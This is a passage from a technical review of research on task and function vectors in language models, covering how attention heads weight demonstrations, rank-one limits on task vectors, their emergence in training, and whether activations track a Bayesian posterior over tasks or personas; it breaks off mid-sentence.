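In Gemma 2 2B, the fitted sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector, where 1 means the same direction, and an R² of at least 0.875. Inserting the fitted sum into prompts without demonstrations recovered most of the real vector's effect on accuracy. The pattern also held in a smaller check with 20 demonstrations, on two tasks in two models. The cosine similarity in that check was 0.85 to 0.97, and the fitted sum reached 82 to 112 per cent of the real vector's accuracy.

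Part of this result follows from how attention works. A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from earlier tokens, so if the attention weights were fixed, the demonstrations' contributions would have to add up. But the weights depend on the whole prompt and always sum to one, so blocking the other demonstrations changes how much attention the remaining one receives. A good fit with weights shared across prompts means that the heads divide their attention in much the same way each time.

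As a control, Wang and colleagues replaced the $v_i$ of each prompt with those of other prompts in the batch, and the cosine similarity was still often about 0.80 to 0.85. When they scrambled the directions of the vectors, it fell to nearly zero. Most of what a demonstration contributes is therefore the same whatever words it contains, as we would expect if it signals the task, while a smaller part is specific to the words.

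### Demonstrations that settle an ambiguous task

Five of the ten tasks included ambiguous demonstrations. For example, "let → let" is correct whether the task is to put verbs into the past tense or to copy the word, while "make → made" rules out copying. Similarly, "menu → menu" could be either a translation from English into French or a copy.

The table gives the fitted weights for the past-tense task in Gemma 2 2B. The prompt had five demonstrations, and the second and fourth were unambiguous. In the "isolated" runs, Wang and colleagues stopped the demonstrations from attending to one another.

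| Run | 1 (ambiguous) | 2 (clear) | 3 (ambiguous) | 4 (clear) | 5 (ambiguous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

In the isolated runs, the weights mainly favour later demonstrations. In the ordinary runs, the two clear demonstrations get most of the weight, and the ambiguous ones after them get almost none. The first demonstration keeps some weight, perhaps because the model can attend only to earlier tokens, so the first demonstration's state can't reflect the clearer examples that follow.

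The heads' attention shifts in the same way. In prompts with ten past-tense demonstrations, three of them clear, the clear ones received 32 per cent of the attention to demonstrations in isolated runs, barely more than an equal share of 30 per cent. In ordinary runs they received 61 per cent.

Attention depends on how well a vector computed at the last token matches a "key" computed at each earlier token. Even in isolated runs, the heads attended somewhat more to clear demonstrations than to ambiguous ones, and replacing the keys of ambiguous demonstrations with keys from clear ones removed this difference. The keys therefore carry some information about how useful a demonstration is, and this information becomes sharper when the demonstrations can attend to one another.

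Interaction between demonstrations could improve the function vector by directing the heads' attention better or by changing the content they read. Wang and colleagues tested these effects separately by taking the attention and the content each from either an ordinary run or one in which the demonstrations were isolated from each other. Across 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, number of demonstrations and order, better-directed attention raised the vector's accuracy by at least five percentage points in 146, and changed content did so in 56. On unambiguous tasks, neither had an effect that large in 48 of 90 combinations.

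On most ambiguous tasks, though not capitalisation, the other demonstrations determined which ones the heads attended to most, while the query mainly affected the total attention they received. This differs from standard theoretical models of in-context learning, in which examples get more attention when their inputs resemble the query. Wang and colleagues also analysed a small one-layer model that must distinguish two tasks. In its best solution, every clear demonstration of a task produces the same vector, and ambiguous demonstrations get less attention whenever clear ones are present.

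A Bayesian learner would also give little weight to "let → let", because both tasks predict it. But attention weights sum to one, so the heads average the evidence from the demonstrations, whereas Bayes' rule adds it up. Whether the resulting state becomes more certain with more demonstrations is a separate question.

The heads may not need a precise representation of the task to choose between demonstrations. In an exploratory test, Wang and colleagues computed the last token's attention query from a prompt with altered demonstrations, such as words paired with themselves or pairs written backwards. On most tasks, the resulting function vectors worked about as well as before.

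### The limit of a single demonstration

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues conjecture that an inserted task vector acts as a single demonstration whose input and output are weighted sums of those in the real demonstrations. The 2026 version of the paper calls this a "representative demonstration".

The conjecture implies a limit on what a task vector can do. Dong and colleagues derive it for linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the step that makes the weights total one. Suppose that each demonstration consists of an input vector $x_i$ and an output vector $y_i$. Up to a constant factor, the best single layer for linear regression predicts

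$$\hat y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x) = Wx, \qquad W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top$$

Each output counts in proportion to the similarity between its input and the query x. Now replace the demonstrations with one weighted sum, where $x^* = \sum \beta_i x_i$ and $y^* = \sum \beta_i y_i$. The prediction becomes

$$\hat y = y^*\,(x^* \cdot x)$$

The product in brackets is a single number, so the query can change only the length and sign of the output, which always lies along $y^*$. W now has rank one. The problem is that multiplying out $y^* x^{*\top}$ gives terms $\beta_i\beta_j\, y_i x_j^\top$ that pair the output of one demonstration with the input of another.

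For example, let "a" be the vector (1, 0) and "A" the vector (0, 1), and let the task be to swap upper and lower case. With both demonstrations available, the layer predicts (0, ½) for "a" and (½, 0) for "A", which are the right directions. Averaging the two demonstrations makes $x^*$ and $y^*$ both (½, ½), so the layer predicts (¼, ¼) for either query, which points halfway between the two letters. Changing the weights in the average doesn't help, because the correct output is along (0, 1) for "a" and along (1, 0) for "A", and $y^*$ can't point in both directions.

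Dong and colleagues proved that a rank-one W can map x to y and y back to x only if y = x or y = −x. They tested Llama 7B on such two-way tasks, which they call bijection tasks, with ten demonstrations. Each cell gives the accuracy with demonstrations, then the accuracy with an activation task vector.

| Task | One direction | Reverse | Both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
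| English to French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
| Present to "-ing" form | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Antonym | – | – | 0.83 / 0.73 |

The clearest result is for upper and lower case, where the model was always correct with demonstrations. With the vector instead, it could find the right letter but not the right case. The results for French are harder to interpret because the model did poorly on the mixed task even with demonstrations.

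Dong and colleagues also compared task vectors with real demonstrations in Llama 13B. On factual tasks, accuracy was 68.8 per cent with the vector and 69.5 per cent with a single real demonstration. On grammatical tasks, it was 85.2 per cent with the vector and 56.2 per cent with the demonstration. If the vector acts as one demonstration, it is often much better than a typical real one. Inserting several vectors into a prompt that already had four demonstrations helped a little on bijection tasks, where accuracy rose from 67.2 per cent without vectors to 70.4 per cent with one and 72.5 per cent with several.

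### Why antonyms still work

The antonym task is its own inverse, so the limit seems to rule it out, yet the vector reaches an accuracy of 0.73 over many adjectives. Dong and colleagues explain this as the case y = −x, with antonyms as opposite vectors. This works for one pair but not for several, so the accuracy needs another explanation. Suppose that "big" is a vector u of length one and "small" is −u. The rank-one matrix that swaps them is $W = -uu^\top$, and all its outputs lie along u. To swap "hot" and "cold" as well, it would need them on the same line, where "cold" and "small" would be indistinguishable to the model.

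The linear formula correctly predicts the failure on two-way tasks, but it also wrongly predicts failure on ordinary tasks. For example, a rank-one matrix can't turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B", because "A" and "B" point in different directions, yet the vector for this task has an accuracy of 0.91. The linear formula therefore can't describe how Llama 7B uses the vector.

The conjecture claims that the model forms the vector linearly from the demonstrations and applies it linearly to the query. Wang and colleagues provide good evidence for a version of the first claim. The second conflicts with the results on ordinary tasks and with Todd and colleagues' evidence for nonlinear computation in later layers. In the one-layer model that Wang and colleagues analyse, attention forms a weighted sum, but a nonlinear function then combines it with the query, so the rank-one limit doesn't apply.

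Yang and colleagues found that processing in later layers is largely linear. This need not contradict the evidence for nonlinear computation, because the model's response could be nearly linear in the vector for any one query and still depend nonlinearly on the query.

Another explanation for the bijection results is that the model has separate, familiar procedures for capitalising letters and making them lower case. A vector from mixed demonstrations may activate both without the rule for choosing between them. With the demonstrations still in the prompt, the model can check which ones match the case of the query. Antonyms and copying each use a single familiar procedure, so one vector is enough. This would explain the exceptions without assuming that opposites are negatives of each other, but the bijection tests don't distinguish this explanation from a limit on the vector itself.

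### How task vectors emerge in training

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, studied when a model begins to represent tasks separately. They trained a 12-layer transformer on four regression tasks. Each task has 16 input numbers, but only four affect the output, and which four depends on the task. A model that identifies the task has only four coefficients to estimate, so it needs fewer examples.

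Early in training, the states for three tasks formed one cluster, and the model behaved as if all 16 inputs might matter. One task then separated from the others, and the model began to solve it as a problem with four inputs. Once all four tasks had separated, the model solved each one this way. Patching in the average state of the correct task reduced the error, while patching in the state of another task increased it sharply. Midway through training, when three tasks still shared a cluster, swapping states among those three did little harm. The model thus learned to distinguish the tasks at the same time as it learned to treat them differently.

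Han and colleagues used a score called task decodability to measure how well the states in pretrained models separate tasks. They recorded the state just before the answer in 100 prompts for each task, found the ten states most similar to each recorded state, and checked whether the most common task among those ten was the correct one. The tasks were finding the first word of a given type, such as a noun, and applying logical operations to binary numbers.

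Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models were generally more accurate on tasks with higher decodability. Patching in the average state improved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by up to about 14 per cent on well-separated tasks such as AND, but by only about 2 per cent on poorly separated ones such as XOR. Decodability and accuracy also rose together as OLMo 7B was trained, though more gradually than in the small model.

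Good task encoding isn't sufficient for good performance, and accuracy can improve without it. On the word-type tasks, a more helpful prompt raised average decodability from 0.68 to 0.97, but accuracy only from 25.5 to 34.4 per cent. Fine-tuning the first ten layers gave similar decodability (0.95) but 69.4 per cent accuracy. On the binary tasks, fine-tuning the last ten layers left decodability at 0.43 but raised accuracy from 26.2 to 66.3 per cent. Some failures therefore come from carrying out the task rather than identifying it.

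In another experiment, Han and colleagues trained a transformer on several families of regression problems. It learned three of them well, even though its states for those three overlapped heavily and it used many of the same attention heads for all of them. It seems to have solved all three with one algorithm. In-context learning therefore doesn't always require a separate state for each task.

The experiments in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* support the same conclusion. A three-layer transformer trained on linear regression formed a task vector. With the vector and no demonstrations, the model's average squared error was about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing, though it did better with demonstrations instead of the vector. The vector formed only when each output directly followed its input in the prompt, with no extra token between them like the arrow that Hendel and colleagues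 used. Deeper models spread the task information over several layers, and in an eight-layer model an extracted vector was almost useless even though the model still learned from demonstrations.

The researchers then added a term to the training objective that penalised errors made with the vector alone. In the eight-layer model, this produced a strong vector at a layer chosen in advance, as long as it wasn't one of the first, and in-context learning worked about as well as before. On the synthetic text of Xie and colleagues, which is generated from explicit latent concepts, the extra training improved both the vector and in-context learning. It also made the model more robust when the concept changed partway through the prompt. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee a compact internal copy of θ, even when θ generated the data.

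Fine-tuning can also create task vectors. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), it produced vectors representing the type of fact shared by a prompt's examples, and these vectors helped the model recall facts of that type from its pretraining.

### Task information that comes and goes

All these methods read the vector just before an answer, so they don't show what happens in the rest of the prompt. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined the other positions in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Their prompts marked each input with "Q:" and each output with "A:". They took the state at each of these formatting tokens, inserted it at the same token in a prompt without demonstrations, and tested whether the model could do the task.

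On most tasks, only the state from the colon just before the answer had much effect. States from the other formatting tokens had almost none, however many demonstrations came before them. But once the prompt contained one complete demonstration, a linear classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from any of these tokens. This was true even among tasks with a shared vocabulary, so the classifier wasn't just recognising their words.

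The states at the colon improved with more demonstrations. Li and colleagues used between 0 and 32 demonstrations, and on 12 of 14 simple tasks the model's accuracy with the vector rose roughly in step with its accuracy with the demonstrations themselves. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. More demonstrations helped the model to count, but even with 32, the vector recovered less than half of the model's accuracy. Counting may depend on intermediate results that a single state doesn't contain.

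A state that doesn't restore the task when inserted at its own position may still contain usable task information. When Li and colleagues moved the state from the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer, it partly restored the task. The information may therefore be present earlier, but in a position or form that the model doesn't use there. Their method also changes only one token at one layer, so it can miss a representation spread over several tokens or layers.

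Li and colleagues also tested composite tasks, in which the model had to perform a different task on each of several words, such as giving the antonym of the first and translating the second. The vector from the colon worked for the first answer but not for later ones. Task information for the later answers appeared at the commas before them, but inserting the states from the commas alone didn't fully restore those tasks. The vector from the colon did work for the entire answer on some tasks that repeat one operation or rearrange a whole list.

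Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, reached a similar conclusion on a much larger set of 3,096 tasks. In Llama 3 8B, the vectors' success varied greatly with the type of task, and complex tasks relied on several vectors for different subtasks.

In these results, task information that a classifier can read persists through the prompt, but inserting it at most positions doesn't make the model do the task. The state that does have this effect appears shortly before an answer. This doesn't fit the idea that the model infers the task once, stores it in one place and refines it as the prompt continues. A transformer has little need to carry the state forward, because each new token can attend to the demonstrations again and the heads can rebuild the vector for the next answer.

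This is compatible with the Bayesian account, since a model could compute the posterior only where it affects the next token. Composite tasks are harder to reconcile with a single internal θ, because in Xie and colleagues' account one latent concept governs the whole document, including the order of its parts, but the vector at the colon often covers only the next part.

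## Do activations track a posterior over tasks?

If a model's internal state tracks a posterior over tasks, each new piece of evidence should change it by the amount Bayes' rule gives. Nobody can check this in a large language model, because its prior over tasks and the probability of a prompt under each task are unknown. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, therefore trained small transformers on artificial data, for which they could calculate the exact posterior at every token.

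### Dice, regression and Markov chains

In the dice experiment, each task is a loaded six-sided die. Yan and colleagues fixed three dice before training. For each training sequence they picked one of the three and rolled it 128 times, and the model learned to predict the next roll. The sequence had no label for the die.

If die k shows face a with probability $p_{k,a}$, and face a has come up $n_a$ times so far, the posterior on die k under a uniform prior is

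$$\alpha_{t,k} = \frac{\prod_a p_{k,a}^{\,n_a}}{\sum_j \prod_a p_{j,a}^{\,n_a}}$$

Each roll multiplies the odds between two dice by the ratio of the probabilities they give to that face.

In the regression experiment, a task is a list of six coefficients, and the model predicts an output from six input numbers after seeing a series of noisy examples. In the Markov-chain experiment, a task is a table of probabilities for moving between six symbols, so the next symbol depends on the current one as well as on the task. The models for dice and Markov chains have six layers and a residual stream of 128 numbers. The regression model has 16 layers.

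### Task vectors as the corners of a triangle

Let $h_t$ be the residual stream after t tokens at some fixed layer, $\mu_t$ its mean over all tasks, and z the task behind the sequence. Yan and colleagues define the vector for task k as

$$\theta_k = \lim_{t\to\infty}\big(\mathbb{E}[h_t \mid z = k] - \mu_t\big)$$

The vector for task k is the average state late in sequences from that task, minus the average over all tasks. It resembles the layer average that Todd and colleagues tried before they turned to attention heads, but subtracting the overall mean makes the vectors sum to zero.

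Four properties then connect these vectors to Bayesian inference.

- **P0, stability.** Late in a long sequence, the task and the current token determine almost the whole state.
- **P1, separation.** The late state is a sum, $\mu_t + \theta_z + \nu_{s_t}$, where the vector $\nu_{s_t}$ depends on the current token but not on the task.
- **P2, interpolation.** Earlier in the sequence, the state contains a mixture of task vectors:

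$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}, \qquad \beta_{t,k}\ge 0,\quad \sum_k \beta_{t,k}=1$$

- **P3, posterior alignment.** The weights of the mixture are the posterior, $\beta_{t,k}\approx\alpha_{t,k}$.

With three tasks, the task vectors are the corners of a triangle. If the model's prior is uniform, its activation should start at the centre, where all three weights are 1/3. As evidence for one task accumulates, the activation should approach that task's corner.

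In the earlier example with two tasks, antonym and association, the triangle shrinks to a line. If θ is the antonym vector, the association vector must be −θ, because the two sum to zero. With a posterior of α on antonym, the mixture is

$$\alpha\theta - (1-\alpha)\theta = (2\alpha - 1)\,\theta$$

| Demonstrations | Posterior on antonym | Task part of the state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.60 θ |
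| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 θ |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.88 θ |

The last step is less than half as long as the others, whereas a state that encoded the log-odds would move by equal steps.

### How closely the weights match

At the end of a sequence, the task and the current token explained more than 91 per cent of the variation in the state in every layer that Yan and colleagues list. The effects of task and token were additive in most layers, but not in the late ones. In the last two layers of the Markov model, the mixture formula had an R² (the share of variation explained) of only 0.60 and 0.52. Most of the discrepancy came from the model's upcoming prediction, which dominates the residual stream near the output. The task made its largest separate contribution in the third and fourth of the six layers, which fits the common practice of extracting task vectors from the middle of a model.

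To test posterior alignment, Yan and colleagues found the point in the triangle closest to each state and compared its weights with the exact posterior. In a middle layer of the Markov model, the weights predicted the posterior with an R² of 0.98 on held-out data, and the largest weight always belonged to the most probable task. Random vectors of the same length gave an R² of 0.16.

The result also holds when the sequences aren't labelled by task. When the researchers removed the effect of the current token and clustered the states, each cluster contained sequences from only one task. The vectors from these clusters matched the posterior just as well.

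Any signal that builds up in favour of the correct task would look somewhat like a posterior. Late in a sequence, the posterior is close to certainty, so any such signal will agree with it. The early tokens are a more informative test, and the average weights followed the posterior there too.

A process whose hidden state keeps changing is a harder test, because a signal that only accumulates couldn't follow the shifting state probabilities. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) describes earlier work in which Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from a three-state hidden Markov model, where the best prediction requires a probability for each state. They could read probabilities close to the Bayesian ones from the final layer with a linear map. These probabilities describe the current state of a single process, though, whereas a task normally stays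 fixed throughout a prompt.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) uses another criterion that would rule out many accumulating signals. If a model tracks only the log-odds of a hidden cause, different observations that produce the same log-odds should put the model in the same state.

### Setting the mixture by hand

The weights could match the posterior without the later layers using them. To test whether they do, Yan and colleagues replaced the task part of the state with a random mixture of the three tasks and left the rest unchanged. If the later layers use the weights as a posterior, the output should mix the three tasks' predictions in the same proportions.

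The KL divergence from this target fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. In the regression model, the typical error from the target fell from 2.8 to 1.1. About a quarter of the original divergence remained in the dice and Markov models, so the match is imperfect.

Further tests on the Markov model ruled out simpler explanations.

| Inserted into the task part of the state | Divergence from the target mixture |
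|---|---|
| Nothing (original state) | 0.23 |
| Mixture of random vectors | 0.22 |
| Mixture of the task vectors | 0.06 |
| Vector of the most likely task only | 0.09 |
| Mixture with the triangle rotated by 60° | 0.11 |
| Mixture with two corners swapped | 0.14 |
| Mixture with all three corners reassigned | 0.20 |

Inserting the whole mixture worked better than inserting only the most likely task, most clearly near the centre of the triangle, where no task dominates. The later layers therefore respond to more than the largest weight. The rotated and reassigned versions failed even though they stay in the same plane as the real triangle, which shows that each corner affects the later layers differently. In these small models, then, the task part of the state both follows the posterior and controls the prediction in a graded way.

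### What the theorem proves

Yan and colleagues also prove that a transformer could turn such a state into the correct Bayesian prediction. Suppose the state contains an exact posterior-weighted mixture and the current token is a. The correct prediction is then $\sum_k \alpha_k\, p_{k,a}$, where $p_{k,a}$ now stands for the whole next-token distribution under task k.

The proof constructs an MLP with one hidden unit for every pair of a task and a token. The unit for task i and token j computes

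$$\max\big(0,\; \alpha_i + \mathbf{1}[j=a] - 1\big)$$

where the middle term is 1 if j is the current token and 0 otherwise. The result is $\alpha_i$ for the current token and zero for every other token, because $\alpha_i$ can't exceed 1. If the prompt ends in "big" and the posterior on antonym is 0.8, the unit for "antonym, big" gives 0.8, the unit for "association, big" gives 0.2, and all the others give zero. Each unit's value multiplies the next-token distribution for its pair, and the sum is the Bayesian average. A second MLP takes logarithms, which the model's output step converts back into probabilities.

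The theorem is about what a transformer can express. It starts from a state that already contains the posterior, so it doesn't explain how the earlier layers compute one. Yan and colleagues add two specially designed layers and an output matrix to the model, and they don't claim that training would produce anything similar. The construction needs 18 units in the first MLP for three tasks and six symbols, but 50 million for a thousand tasks and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Yan and colleagues present these sizes only as upper bounds.

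### Tasks outside the training set

A mixture of three known dice can't describe every new die. If none of the three shows a six more than 30 per cent of the time, no mixture of them will either, however many sixes come up. A model could instead start from a prior over all possible dice. With the uniform prior from which Yan and colleagues drew the training dice, the predicted probability of face a after t rolls is

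$$\frac{n_a + 1}{t + 6}$$

After 12 rolls with six sixes, the probability of another six is 7/18, or 0.39.

Both predictions are Bayesian, but they use different priors. Yan and colleagues call the prediction with a prior over the training tasks "retrieval" and the one with a prior over all possible tasks "extrapolation". *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) makes a similar comparison without using activations. It recovers a trained transformer's implicit prior and posterior from its predictions and compares them with two reference posteriors as the number of training tasks varies.

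To find out when a model uses each method, Yan and colleagues drew 90 per cent of the training sequences from three major tasks and the rest from up to 1,024 minor tasks. The model's predictions were closer to retrieval when there were few minor tasks, but shifted to extrapolation during training when there were many.

The amount of data per task explains most of this shift. When the number of minor tasks grew but each kept the same share of the data, the Markov model continued to use retrieval up to 256 minor tasks, the largest number in that test. Widening the residual stream from 32 to 512 dimensions only postponed the shift, from about 32 minor tasks to about 390.

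As models learned to extrapolate, their states on new tasks left the plane of the triangle and became nearly orthogonal to it. Low overlap means little on its own, because two random planes in 128 dimensions are also nearly orthogonal. But in the Markov model, the directions that mattered most for new tasks at first overlapped with the triangle's plane five to nine times as much as expected by chance, and this overlap fell to chance level as the model learned to extrapolate.

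Yan and colleagues then tested whether the two methods depend on different parts of the state. In one set of runs, they suppressed the plane of the triangle. In another, they suppressed a few directions outside it, chosen because removing them hurt performance on minor tasks the most. They didn't use the major tasks to find these directions. Each percentage below is the resulting increase in loss relative to the total reduction in loss that the context had provided.

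| Model | Plane suppressed: major tasks | Plane suppressed: new tasks | Other directions suppressed: major tasks | Other directions suppressed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

This is a double dissociation, in which each intervention damages one ability and largely spares the other. Suppressing random directions raised the loss on new tasks by only 2 to 3 per cent. Some figures exceed 100 per cent because the researchers subtracted more than the whole component, which reversed its sign. The separation holds in the middle layers and disappears in the last ones, where both methods contribute to the same prediction.

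Task vectors therefore carry only part of what these models infer, a posterior over a fixed set of familiar tasks. For a new die, the directions outside the plane mostly encode the running frequencies of the faces, particularly in later layers. Those frequencies summarize the evidence without identifying a task from a list. However, the statistics of a new Markov chain predicted where the model's state fell within the plane with an R² of 0.49, so the state still reflected which familiar tasks the new one resembled.

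### A case with no compact task vector

In a fourth experiment, each task is one of the 16,796 possible strings of 20 balanced brackets. Yan and colleagues scattered the brackets of a string, in order, among random digits. To predict the next bracket, a model has to use all the brackets so far.

The number of brackets still open left 58 to 84 per cent of the variation in the model's state unexplained, depending on the layer, while the full list of brackets so far left only 2 to 4 per cent. The model had stored the whole history, and its state didn't settle into a fixed task vector plus a vector for the current token.

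The model may still be doing Bayesian inference without a compact summary of the task. The brackets so far determine exactly which strings are still possible, so a model that stores them has all the information in the posterior. A long but limited memory doesn't cause the same problem. For Markov chains in which each symbol depends on the previous ten, the task and those ten symbols again explained more than 90 per cent of the variation. It isn't yet known which kinds of natural text allow a compact task summary.

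### Refining the estimate from layer to layer

Yan and colleagues follow the state from token to token. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, propose a theory of how it develops from layer to layer. At each layer, every example contributes to a shared average,

$$\varphi_{\ell+1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_{\ell+1}(x_i, y_i, \Phi_\ell)$$

where $\Phi_\ell$ contains the averages from all earlier layers. Raj and Reddy call these averages function vectors. The function λ determines what each example contributes, and it can depend on $\Phi_\ell$. The results of one layer can therefore change what the next layer measures, much as a player of twenty questions chooses each question in light of the previous answers. A model with one layer has to choose all its questions in advance.

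Whether this flexibility helps depends on the prior. Raj and Reddy studied linear regression, where the hidden variable is a vector of coefficients. If its prior is Gaussian, the best next measurement doesn't depend on the results of earlier ones, and several narrow layers do no better than a single wide one.

They contrast this with a prior shaped like a tree, with eight levels of branching and 256 leaves, each of which is a task. Every branching point has its own coefficient, which is nonzero only for the tasks below it. A model can measure the coefficient at the root, use its sign to choose a branch, and then do the same at the next branching point. Apart from noise, each step halves the number of possible tasks.

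The trained transformers largely behaved as the theory predicts. With a Gaussian prior, deep and shallow models had about the same error. With the tree prior, a deep model did better than the best single-layer strategy Raj and Reddy could find, even though both could pass the same total amount of information between tokens. The deep model still did worse than the step-by-step strategy from the theory.

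Raj and Reddy also replaced the model's attention keys with keys from a run on a different task, starting at a chosen layer. The error rose sharply when the two tasks separated near the root and the replacement started early. It hardly changed for neighbouring tasks or late replacements. The intermediate states therefore control what the later layers gather from the examples.

If language models work in a similar way, a vector from an early layer might represent "translation" and one from a later layer "translation into French". However, Raj and Reddy tested only regression, and their function vector is a set of measurements from which one could calculate the posterior. An average doesn't record how many examples went into it, but the posterior depends on that number. The theory avoids this problem by assuming a very large number of examples with a fixed overall level of noise. In their conference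 talk *Statistical Mechanics of Function Vectors*, Raj and Reddy instead interpret a function vector as a state specifying a prior over functions. The two descriptions are compatible, since the posterior after the demonstrations is the prior for the query.

### Word tasks and personas in pretrained models

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters each. They used 12 of Todd and colleagues' word tasks, including antonyms and English–French translation. For comparison, they made up unnatural tasks, such as writing a word twice or spelling the answer backwards.

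In the middle layers, the models' states on prompts for the ordinary tasks moved towards the corresponding task vector as demonstrations were added. After 20 demonstrations, the average weight on the correct task was 0.94 to 0.96. On prompts for the unnatural tasks, the largest weight was only 0.37 to 0.51, and in 11 of the models the states were nearly orthogonal to the space of task vectors. The exception was Gemma 3 4B, where even the states on ordinary prose overlapped strongly with that space.

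The first few demonstrations fit the Bayesian account less well. With five tasks to choose from, the correct task had the largest weight 18 to 32 per cent of the time after one demonstration, where chance is 20 per cent, and at least 97 per cent of the time after four. A single pair such as "hot → chaud" already rules out antonyms and plurals, so a good posterior should change a lot after one demonstration. The weights may have been slow to identify the task because the task vectors came from prompts with 20 demonstrations and fit short prompts poorly. Li and colleagues found that a linear classifier could identify the task almost perfectly after one demonstration, so the activations probably contained the information in another form.

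Another experiment replaced tasks with personas, using data from Bigelow and colleagues' study of how a model's beliefs change. The three personas were psychopathy, interest in science and agreeableness. The prompt listed statements that someone with one of these personas would make about themselves, then asked for another. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 with no statements to about 0.95 with 128 statements, and a Qwen model gave similar results.

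This evidence is observational, because Yan and colleagues didn't intervene on the states of the pretrained models. There is also no true posterior to compare the weights with.

### A posterior or a running average

Both ends of the persona curve follow largely from the method. With no statements, the prompts for all three personas are identical, so each weight must be 1/3. The persona vectors come from prompts with 128 statements, so a new prompt of the same length and persona should produce activations close to the matching vector. Only the part of the curve between these ends can distinguish a posterior from another signal that accumulates across statements.

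The table compares the measured weight for psychopathy with a simple Bayesian calculation. The calculation assumes that the three personas start out equally likely and that each statement provides the same amount of independent evidence. That amount is chosen so that the calculated and measured weights match at four statements.

| Statements | Measured weight | Posterior with equal evidence per statement |
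|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 0.73 | >0.99 |
| 128 | 0.95 | >0.99 |

The measured weight rises far too slowly after the first few statements. It also describes the state poorly for much of the range. The plane of the three persona vectors explained only 5 per cent of the variation at four statements and 33 per cent at 64, compared with 72 per cent at 128.

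Yan and colleagues also mixed two personas in prompts of 32 statements. The weight on psychopathy rose almost linearly with its share of the statements, with a correlation of 0.985. They take this as evidence that the state can represent intermediate beliefs. But a posterior over single personas should change much more abruptly. Under the same assumptions as in the table, the posterior for psychopathy is 0.93 with 24 psychopathy statements and eight science statements, and 0.06 with those numbers swapped. The correlation isn't enough to distinguish a linear relation from this steeper curve, which would also have a correlation of about 0.98 with the share of statements. If the relation is close to linear, the weight looks more like an average of the statements than a sum of their evidence.

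Both results have Bayesian explanations. Statements from one persona repeat the same few traits, so later ones may add little new evidence. The model's latent concepts may also include people of mixed character, and for such a person the model should estimate the share of each kind of statement. When the prior and likelihood are unknown, almost any smooth curve could be the posterior of some Bayesian model.

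In a question-and-answer version, the weight correlated at 0.92 with the log-odds of the model giving the answer that fits the persona. This connects the state to behaviour, but both quantities rise with the number of statements, so any signal that accumulates would show some correlation.

A better test would compare prompts with the same mix of statements but different lengths. For example, one prompt could have three statements for one persona and one for another, and a longer prompt could have 24 and eight. A running average would give the same weights for both prompts, but by Bayes' rule the longer one should leave the model much more certain.

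## Does adding a vector change the model's prior?

Yan and colleagues only observed the states of pretrained models. Bigelow and colleagues used the same kind of persona data but intervened, adding a steering vector to a model's activations at different strengths. They also varied the number of demonstrations in the prompt and fitted one equation to the results. They interpret the demonstrations as evidence for a latent concept and the vector as a change to that concept's prior.

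### Evidence and steering in one equation

The equation compares a target concept c, such as a psychopathic persona, with its complement c′, which covers everything else. As in the two-task example, it adds the evidence to the log prior odds.

To estimate the evidence, Bigelow and colleagues count the answers in the prompt that conflict with each concept. If every demonstration fits the persona, none conflicts with c and all N conflict with c′, so the evidence should grow in proportion to N. Language models learn more slowly than this. In earlier studies, the loss on the n-th demonstration fell roughly as $A/n^{\alpha}$, and adding this up over N demonstrations gives about $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, with $\gamma = A/(1-\alpha)$. For a prompt x and a steering vector of strength m, the full equation is

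$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant b is the log prior odds without steering, and a is the effect of one unit of steering.

The exponent comes from observed behaviour, not Bayes' rule. For an ideal learner with independent demonstrations, α would be 0. With α = 0.5, 16 demonstrations provide only four times as much evidence as one.

With a discount like this, a posterior also fits Yan and colleagues' persona weights better. If 1 − α = 0.42 and γ = 0.29 for the evidence against each rival persona, the predicted weights after 1, 4, 16, 64 and 128 statements are 0.40, 0.46, 0.56, 0.72 and 0.82. These are within 0.04 of the measured weights except at 128 statements. However, the extra constant makes the Bayesian account harder to refute.

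### Why the effect of steering should add

The term am follows from an assumption about how the model represents concepts. Suppose that a hidden state v is a sum of nearly orthogonal concept directions, and that a linear readout gives the log-odds of the target concept:

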